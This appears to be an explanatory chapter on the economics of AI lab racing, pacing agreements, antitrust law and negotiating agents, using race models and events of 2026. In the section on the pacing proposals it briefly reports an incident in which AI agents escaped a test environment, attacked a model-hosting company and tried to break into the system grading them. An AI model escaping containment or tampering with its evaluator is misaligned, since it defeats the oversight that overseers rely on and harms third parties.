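AI systems already negotiate, though Shahidi and colleagues describe their performance as imperfect. In a 2025 experiment they cite, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models act as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Users got significantly different results depending on which model represented them, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. Better models may well overcome these problems of competence.

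It is harder to predict whether better models would waste less surplus. People in laboratory experiments beat the theoretical limit by talking, partly because many were more honest than a purely self-interested bargainer would be. An agent that pursued its owner's interests perfectly would lack that honesty. In the uniform case, two such agents with no way to prove their valuations could capture at most 84 percent of the surplus, so they might do worse than two people talking in person. Two agents that were both unwilling to lie could capture all of it, but each owner would then have a reason to switch to a less honest model. The chapter by Shahidi and colleagues treats the overall effect of agents on welfare as an open empirical question, which seems right.

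Knowing only how often agents reach a deal isn't enough to answer that question. In the uniform case, agents that always agreed would create no surplus on average, because their bad deals would cancel out the good ones, while the best voluntary procedure closes a deal only 28 percent of the time. A useful test would give each agent a secret value, as the laboratory studies do, and compare the surplus the agents create with both the full-information total and the 84 percent limit. It would also pair strong models with weak ones to find out whether a stronger negotiator increases the surplus or only takes more of it.

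## AI developers: what a joint slowdown is worth and whether it would hold

In the delay contract, v and c were given. For real AI labs, the value of waiting depends on how dangerous a race is, how much a lab gains from speed, and what the other labs do next. Several economists have modeled this value, and their models also help show whether a pacing agreement, in which labs limit how fast frontier AI advances, could survive without a court to enforce it.

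Most of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they know more about each other's capabilities.

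### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that neither firm can change.

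A disaster can't happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which a disaster arrives, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because the existing system remains too capable until safety catches up.

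Until a disaster, firm i earns profits at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. The firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. The firm's payoff is

∫ from 0 to ∞ of e^(−rt) × (chance of no disaster by time t) × exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ) dt,

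where r is the discount rate.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that racing raises a firm's annual profit growth by 40 percentage points and a rival's racing lowers it by 30, so profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race. Safety advances at half the top speed. If both firms pace, meaning they advance exactly as fast as safety, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. Both firms use an annual discount rate of 20 percent, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold.

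If the firms start level at the threshold and pace forever, each one's payoff is 1/(0.20 − 0.05), or about 6.7 years of current profits. If they race forever, it is 1/(0.20 − 0.10 + λ), because the hazard λ adds to the discount rate. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, that is 5 years of profits. The joint slowdown therefore raises each firm's payoff by about 1.7 years of profits, or a third.

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. If racing from the threshold is worth R years of current profits, the effective hazard is

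1/R − (r − α + β).

### When pacing enforces itself

The outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In the example these are 5 and 20 percent a year.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth that both firms get by racing together. If the hazard is below it, the firms prefer racing to a joint slowdown, so slowing down creates no surplus for them to share. No threat could make them pace forever either, because a firm that always races never falls behind, so it gets at least the payoff it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does.

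Between the cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Pacing holds because a firm that speeds up expects its rival to do the same, which leaves both with the lower racing payoff. Racing can also hold, because a leader that slows down alone gives up 20 percent growth a year while its rival keeps racing, and with a hazard of 10 percent, slowing down doesn't reduce the risk enough to make up for that.

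Above 20 percent, a leader does better to slow down even if its rival always races, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium, though pacing still is.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Both race (years of profit) | Both pace (years of profit) | Equilibrium | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.7 | 6.7 | Racing only | None |
| 6% | 6.3 | 6.7 | Both | 5 months |
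| 10% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Both | 2.4 years |
| 15% | 4.0 | 6.7 | Both | 5.9 years |
| 25% | 2.9 | 6.7 | Pacing only | Any |

Talking is most useful in the middle range, where the firms don't need side payments or a court but each has to expect the other to slow down. A meeting or a public commitment might be enough to create that expectation.

Faster safety research also helps, because the firms then give up less growth by pacing. If safety advanced at 80 percent of the top speed instead of 50, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 8 percent.

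But the firms can wait too long to slow down. Suppose the hazard is 10 percent and both firms are already above the threshold. While they pause, they still face that hazard and forgo growth until safety catches up. If that would take more than about 2.3 years, racing on is worth more to them than pausing, even though they would have paced if they had started from the threshold.

The result also depends on a pause eventually making the firms safe. In an extension of their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that firms remain exposed to the danger after they stop. In that case, firms that already expect a disaster have little left to protect, so a severe hazard ends the race only if the hazard is still growing, and raising the hazard at every level of capability makes the race longer.

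Even a stable agreement may not be as safe as outsiders would like. When the hazard is constant and moderate and running ahead is profitable enough, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but accept some risk of disaster.

### Progress that rivals can't see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm notices immediately when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and release them after a fixed lag. A model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm releases it. A firm that breaks the agreement can race in secret for the whole lag and keep the lead it has built.

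The last column of the table shows how long the lag in detecting cheating can be before firms gain by cheating. If the hazard is 10 percent, pacing holds even with a lag of more than two years. If it is 6 percent, the agreement is worth so little to the firms that six months of secrecy is enough to break it. The tolerable lag is shortest where the surplus is smallest, so labs that see only a modest danger need the most transparency.

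When labs can't see each other's progress, racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk. If the labs are equally advanced and one expects the other to race regardless, slowing down alone doesn't keep the frontier any closer to safety.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having an evaluator from METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, work inside the lab. This would shorten the lag without requiring the firm to release anything.

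### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race among three labs. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power, or compute, to devote to making its models more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout. It devotes 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

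Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means spending more months with dangerous systems. In Gan's baseline, the first effect is larger.

A lab that takes T months gets

(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ),

where B is what the lab is worth anyway, Π is a prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. When the labs are level, p is one third. A lab that finishes a year before two level rivals has a 55 percent chance.

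The table compares racing with following a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their total payoff. The last column is calculated from Gan's formula and reported results.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff per lab (racing = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 1.0 |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% | 2.1 |
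| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% | 3.3 |

On these assumptions, each lab would more than triple its expected payoff by accepting the common rule, and even a one-year delay would double it.

But Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and by the same calculation each lab gains only about 19 percent. The labs' surplus therefore depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

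The payoff also leaves out what labs earn from customers before the takeoff ends, which matters more over 69 months than over 18. A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a complete pause, and the labs finish within 69 months only because Gan assumes their compute keeps doubling every six months. If their compute stayed constant, the same share would take them more than 70 years by Gan's formula.

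### The prize and the shared hazard

Gan explains the racing speed by how much a lab needs another month of delay to reduce the cumulative hazard before it will accept the delay. Under the common rule, the labs lose only their discount rate by delaying, 0.25 percent a month, so they keep slowing down until another month would reduce the hazard by less than that.

A lab deciding alone has two further reasons to hurry. A month's delay also reduces the expected value of its stake by 2.5 percent, because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. And when one lab waits, it removes only a third as much risk as when all three wait. It therefore accepts the month only if a delay by everyone would save

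3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 percent,

or 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

If the labs did not compete for the prize, the threshold would be 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent. They would take 55 months and face a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. If they still competed but each counted all the hazard from its own research, the threshold would be 2.75 percent and the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent.

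The two causes multiply each other, so the share of the danger each explains depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but 39 percent if the shared hazard has already been dealt with. The contest's average share is 65 percent, which falls to 44 percent when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

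These percentages don't test whether labs race for the prize, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50 percent of their compute on research, and attributed to the contest any speed that the other causes couldn't explain.

No strength of contest produces the 50 percent if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because hurrying through the dangerous levels then greatly reduces exposure. The same is true if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Discounting and the shared hazard alone would then make labs race faster than the model assumes. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier, but anyone who puts the risk at 10 percent even at full speed can't use the baseline results.

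Requiring more safety work reduces risk much less without a common rule on speed. In Gan's model, when every lab has to raise the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent.

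### Would the labs keep to it?

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the full rule would bring. Near an equal start, however, three labs respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times B, and they speed up if it is worth less.

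The common rule isn't stable in this model. If two labs keep to it and the third raises its research share to 3.1 percent, the third finishes in about 37 months instead of 69. Under Gan's payoff formula, its payoff rises from 3.3 to about 5.7 times the racing payoff, while the other two labs' payoffs fall to about 1.8 times. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion mainly because their firms can respond to each other. Gan's labs choose a research share once, so no lab can speed up to punish a cheat. If they could, the threat would be strong, judging by the same figures, because a lab that cheated and immediately set off a race would end up with roughly 1 instead of 3.3.

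Letting the labs respond to cheating might still not be enough to make a slowdown hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the race never ends, so firms always have future profits to lose. Gan's race does end, and in such a race a lab that cheats late enough may win before anyone can react.

Growing compute makes this worse. By Gan's formulas, labs under the common rule would be halfway through the takeoff after about 64 months, with around 1,700 times the compute they started with. A lab that then moved half of that compute into research could finish the takeoff in less than a week. Monthly inspections would be useless by then unless the agreement also limited the labs' chips or gave someone else control over them.

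A self-enforcing agreement is therefore most plausible early on, while labs are close to the safety threshold and no lab can win in one sprint. Later, it would need much faster detection or physical limits.

### What rivals should know

Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency seems to conflict with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge of rivals can increase the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, help explain the apparent conflict. They model states that trade safety for speed in developing a dangerous military technology, and compare races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. When capabilities become public, states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and compete harder. In their model, races are also usually more dangerous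 when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

Once labs have agreed to pace, they can use information differently, to check whether the others are complying. An evaluator could report only whether a lab is within the agreed limit, just as the auditor for the delay contract reported only whether c was below a certain price. This would reveal less about who is ahead than a full report would.

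Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. All the labs then work from the same frontier, so none can win the prize by being faster. Each lab's research also brings the finish and the danger closer for everyone in the same proportion, so each lab weighs the two as the whole group would. In the model, labs slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement.

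As Gan points out, real publication involves delays, labs would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, so it leaves out people who might use the published findings to do harm. Each lab would have a strong reason to hold back its best result, so an agreement to publish would be at least as hard to enforce as a limit on speed.

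### More labs, and reasons to wait

In Gan's baseline, two racing labs face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, three face 75 percent, and four or five face 81 percent. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Their firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.

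They also find a critical number of firms above which everyone keeps racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris (2026) account of the work that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Firms in that position could all gain by stopping together, so continued racing is poor evidence that labs have nothing to gain from an agreement.

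*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the cost of catastrophe has no effect on any player's decision, because everyone bears it. This would be true if a player's restraint did not change the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can make a disaster less likely by waiting, so it does take that cost into account.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic than Gan about one firm going first. According to UChicago Harris, rivals in their model should slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution, and all of them can end up better off. One lab's commitment can also slow the others in Gan's model, but Gan's figures suggest that it would not slow them nearly enough.

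In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, limiting chips delays AGI but could make the outcome of a race between two labs more dangerous. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost. Under a slowdown agreement, a lab already waiting for this reason would be paid for a delay it had planned anyway.

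### Labs that disagree, and everyone else

In both Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's, the labs agree about how dangerous AI is, but real labs disagree. In the earlier example, suppose that lab A thinks the hazard is 10 percent a year and lab B thinks it is 3 percent. Pacing then seems worth 1.7 years of profits to A but seems to cost B 1.0 years of profits. If their current profits are equal, A could pay B an amount between these two, and both would expect to gain. The payments would have to last as long as the agreement, because B would go back to racing once they stopped. Neither model includes such payments, so both models may understate what labs could achieve by bargaining.

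They also take the number of labs as fixed. A new lab, or a foreign one outside the agreement, would reduce what members gain by waiting.

The models' biggest omission is everyone outside the labs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only loss from a disaster is the firms' profits. Gan's common rule likewise maximises the labs' payoff, which leaves out the people a catastrophe would harm and the customers who would wait longer for better AI. The pace that is best for the labs could therefore be too fast or too slow for the world.

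This matters most when the labs themselves would not gain from a joint slowdown. With a hazard of 3 percent, pacing would cost the two firms in the example a combined total of about 2.1 years of one firm's profits. If they race, the expected cost to outsiders is about 13 percent of the harm a disaster would do them, even at the firms' own high discount rate. So pacing is worthwhile overall if a disaster would cost outsiders more than about 16 years of one firm's current profits, before counting the benefits of faster AI that outsiders would give up. A disaster that ended the whole industry could easily cost that much.

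Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms considered some of these outside losses. Legal liability could make them do so, but only up to the amount a lab could still pay after a disaster had ended its profits.

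## AI developers: the pacing proposals of 2026, antitrust law and the White House accord

In the race models, labs could gain a great deal by slowing down together if each could count on the others to do the same. During 2026, several leading developers said publicly that they wanted a slower pace. Their attempts to coordinate face most of the obstacles described so far, and also the law against agreements between competitors.

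### From one lab's pledge to a White House accord

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race models would predict this of a lab that has to slow down alone.

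In July, senior employees of several top labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as the Hindustan Times reported in *'Violates antitrust laws'*. The same month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

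Anthropic's chief executive cited that incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September. He proposed that every frontier lab let outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek similar terms with authoritarian ones. He didn't ask anyone to stop training models, but he thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

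The replies came quickly. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised the same access for evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, also agreed. He added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably.

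Six days after the essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for agreeing to slow down. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (the four defendants, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

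In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. It also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the general pace of progress and the use of AI to build its successors.

### Why a payment for delay looks like a cartel

One of Coase's conditions is that the parties are free to contract. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as those that fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, regardless of their effect. They judge other kinds under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If a court saw a pacing agreement as merely a restriction on output, the labs' safety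 motive would probably not make it legal.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. A lab that said competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

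The nearest precedent for the delay contract comes from the drug industry. Solvay had a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and a company later called Actavis wanted to sell a generic copy. Solvay sued for infringement, and the companies settled in 2006. Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, officially for promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, argued that the real purpose of the payments was to share monopoly profits.

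Suppose the brand-name company earns $100 million a year alone. If the generic company enters the market, competition cuts that to $40 million, and the generic company earns $20 million. A year's delay is therefore worth $60 million to the brand-name company and costs the generic company $20 million, so both benefit if the brand-name company pays the generic company any amount between those figures. This is the delay contract with v = 60 and c = 20. But the surplus of $40 million comes from patients and insurers, who would have paid less if the companies had competed. They lose at least as much as the companies gain, and more if higher prices make some patients go without the drug.

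In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that such a settlement can break antitrust law even if it ends before the patent does. Courts must judge these settlements under the rule of reason rather than treat them as illegal *per se*, and a large payment with no good explanation is evidence that it is meant to avoid competition. The Court added that the companies could still agree, without a payment, on an entry date before the patent expires.

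If lab A pays lab B to postpone a training run, A's legal position may be worse than Solvay's, because Solvay had a patent that might have kept Actavis out anyway, while A has no right to stop B. The reason A values the delay also matters, though a court would see the same payment whatever the reason. If all of the 0.5 comes from keeping customers who would have moved to B, the contract is an ordinary cartel, but it may benefit the world if the value comes from avoiding a shared danger.

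The legal risk can outweigh the surplus. In an earlier example, the labs gained 0.2 from the delay and B's customers lost 0.6. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their loss, or 1.8 here, so the delay would be worthwhile for the labs only if they thought their chance of losing in court was below 11 percent. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so if B took A's money and started anyway, A might have no remedy.

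### The partial cover for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and extended to joint production in 1993, gives rivals some protection when they do research together. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a joint venture that fits the act's definition. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can collect only their actual loss instead of three times that amount. In the example, the labs could then accept up to a 33 percent chance of losing.

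However, the definition generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. A joint laboratory for safety tests could qualify, but a promise by each lab to slow its own training probably would not. A 2004 amendment extended some of the protection to standards bodies but not to the companies that take part in them, so creating one would not fully protect the labs either.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists seven ways labs could cooperate directly. They could test each other's models, report incidents, share safety methods, pool computing power, build models for evaluation, set standards, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The agreed pause is closest to a restriction on output. Holland & Knight similarly says a court would view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a promise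 to invest jointly in safety while each lab decides its own timetable.

### The subscribers' case

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely almost entirely on public statements. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a government waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

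They object to an agreement that makes subscriptions worth less than they would be under competition. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a lab slowing down on its own.

The public statements seem to be weak evidence of a bargain. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's, which read only "Dario is right", endorsed Amodei's full plan. Nobody named a speed, a date or a penalty. This may help the companies in court, but it also means they hadn't yet agreed on anything that could slow the race.

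### The dispute over an exemption

In a 2024 submission quoted by Felstead, Anthropic urged regulators to issue guidance on how far AI companies may coordinate on safety. In his September essay, Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). By October the request seems to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

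The phrase in that headline comes from Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, who said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He worries that rules would make it expensive to enter the industry while the exemption let existing companies act together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects similar objections from officials of the previous administration. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thinks existing laws can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

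Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company that persuades everyone to slow down may keep its lead longer. That is a good reason not to let the leader write the terms, though it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

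Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

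The two sides are partly talking about different activities. OpenAI and the critics seem right that labs can admit evaluators, share reports of attacks and test each other's models without an antitrust exemption. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems, and their statement could serve as a model. But Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, so Amodei's concern about those agreements is reasonable.

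The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and state in a letter that it doesn't intend to sue, and Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, has offered the labs a meeting. But such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so the four subscribers could still sue for triple damages. Only Congress could fully remove that risk. A law that sets the pace directly, as Amodei proposed in November, would avoid the problem because each lab would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. It would also replace bargaining with an order, so its value would depend on how well legislators judged the right speed.

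### Who is missing, and how the others could pay

The accord covers more of the industry than the September exchange did. Nvidia's signature could be important because chips are one of the few things an agreement could physically control, but Nvidia also profits when labs race to buy more of them. The signatories don't include Chinese developers or companies yet to be founded. The labs' customers took no part in the negotiations either, and the lawsuit is one of the few ways they can affect the outcome.

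Cash is the form of payment most likely to alarm a court, so labs may prefer to exchange promises. Suppose slowing down costs each of two labs 0.3 and is worth 0.5 to the other. If both slow down, each has a net gain of 0.2 and neither pays the other.

Such a swap works less well between unequal labs. Suppose that when the leader pauses, it loses 0.6 and its rival gains 0.8, and that when the rival pauses, it loses 0.1 and the leader gains 0.3. If both paused, they would gain 0.4 in total, but the rival would gain 0.7 and the leader would lose 0.3. The leader will therefore refuse unless it receives at least 0.3 in some other form. It might accept computing power or access to the rival's safety research, but a court could treat either as a payment.

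This helps explain why Altman matched Amodei's pledge on evaluators and not a limit on speed. Admitting evaluators is probably a similar burden for both companies, and it is a small one compared with giving up months of progress. Altman's promise got nothing from Anthropic in return, because Anthropic had already committed itself. A lab that wants to use its own restraint to get a rival to slow down has to offer to slow down only if the rival does. But the more clearly it states that condition, the more its offer looks like half of an illegal agreement. Unconditional pledges are legally safer, but they let each lab benefit from the other's restraint without returning it.

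How much matching helps also depends on what the labs match. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which good practices at one lab attract staff and customers until other labs copy them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which leads others to do the same, and that its safety standard is still far too low to make this worthwhile.

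### What evaluators inside a lab can reveal

According to Amodei, embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims, report incidents, and help assess how models behave during and after training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check compliance "at the level of nuts and bolts". In bargaining terms, they are a disclosure device that lets a lab prove to its rivals that it follows its stated practices without opening its files to them.

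Evaluators could solve one of the hardest problems of hidden information. In the earlier example, only B knew k, the business it would lose by waiting, and s, the harm an early start would do to each lab. B should wait when k = 0.5 and s = 0.3, and start when k = 0.3 and s = 0.1, but no payment could separate the two cases because B's net cost of waiting, k − s, is 0.2 in both. If an evaluator measures s and reports it to A, A will pay up to s for the delay, and B can name the price. When s is 0.3, B asks for slightly less than that, which covers its net cost, and waits. When s is 0.1, A will pay too little to cover that cost, so B starts. B makes the right decision in both cases, even though k is still secret.

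Real evaluators can't measure danger in dollars, and two evaluators could disagree about the same model. They might also reveal too much, since A may speed up if it learns that B's model is dangerous because it is very capable. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting only on compliance, but they would then need a separate way to warn others about a specific danger.

The evaluators' independence also matters. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while a lab that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Doing so would at least be a visible warning, as would refusing to admit them after most other labs had.

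### Staying out and breaking the promise

Nothing in the September pledges or the accord stops a lab from staying out. A lab that did so would benefit from a safer frontier and might win some of the members' customers. The agreements have no trade ban like the one in the Montreal Protocol, and no rule that they take effect only when enough labs have joined. A chip supplier or a large customer such as a government could penalise outsiders by refusing to deal with them, but if the labs organised such a boycott, they would face another antitrust problem.

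How quickly others could notice cheating depends on what the labs promise to limit. Holland & Knight lists three possibilities: the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Large-scale training leaves traces in chip orders and electricity use. Outsiders would find it harder to see how much of a lab's research its own models are doing, so a limit on that would depend heavily on evaluators.

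Musk's suggestion that companies continue their research but hold back releases would make detection harder, because labs could develop in secret for longer, and it might not remove the danger. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were running an internal OpenAI research model, so holding back releases would not have prevented it. The incident contradicts Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that an unreleased model creates no risk.

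Someone has to respond to cheating as well as detect it. The labs can threaten to speed up again if one of them cheats, but the accord has no deposit or penalty clause to back that threat, and they would need a legal contract to add one.

Public promises have some legal force because the FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers about its practices. But a company that openly changes its policy first, as Anthropic did in February, is harder to accuse of deception. Such pledges are therefore likely to hold while they are easy to keep and to weaken when a rival catches up, which is when they would matter most.

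### A matchmaker that charges a fee

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes paying for safety out of the labs' gains from cooperation. A voluntary body would find pairs of labs that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or discoveries, and help them make a deal. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who recommended taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others.

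The proposal builds on a 2025 model by D. Tan, in which labs may race even though they all expect to lose. Suppose the prize is worth 3 and developing it costs the first lab 1. The first lab gets 80 percent of the prize and the second gets 20 percent. There is an 80 percent chance that the technology is safe. If it isn't, nobody gets the prize and each lab loses 10. The first lab then expects

0.8 × 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −1.08,

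and the second expects

0.8 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.52.

Both would be better off if neither went ahead, but each would rather be first than second. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". In this example the region runs from about 2.1 to 4.7 and disappears only when the chance of safety reaches about 97 percent. The matchmaker's fund is meant to raise that chance in time.

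Kapelko finds that cooperation without the fee increases expected harm. When two labs pool their resources, both deploy sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. The fee therefore has to equal the extra expected harm. Suppose a deal would raise the value of each lab's project by 10 percent, for a total gain of 0.6. If safety knowledge builds up at the same rate as projects grow in value, Kapelko's formula gives a fee of 0.4, so the labs still gain 0.2.

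Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to exceed any reasonable fee by a wide margin. But if an accident would cause harm of 20 instead of 10, the fee in the example rises to 0.8, and the labs will refuse the deal. A larger gain from cooperation wouldn't help, because it would speed up the race and raise the fee in the same proportion. If the fee covers harm to everyone outside the labs, as Pigou's principle requires, it may often be too high for the labs to accept. The fee would then prevent a harmful deal, but the fund would receive nothing and the original race would continue.

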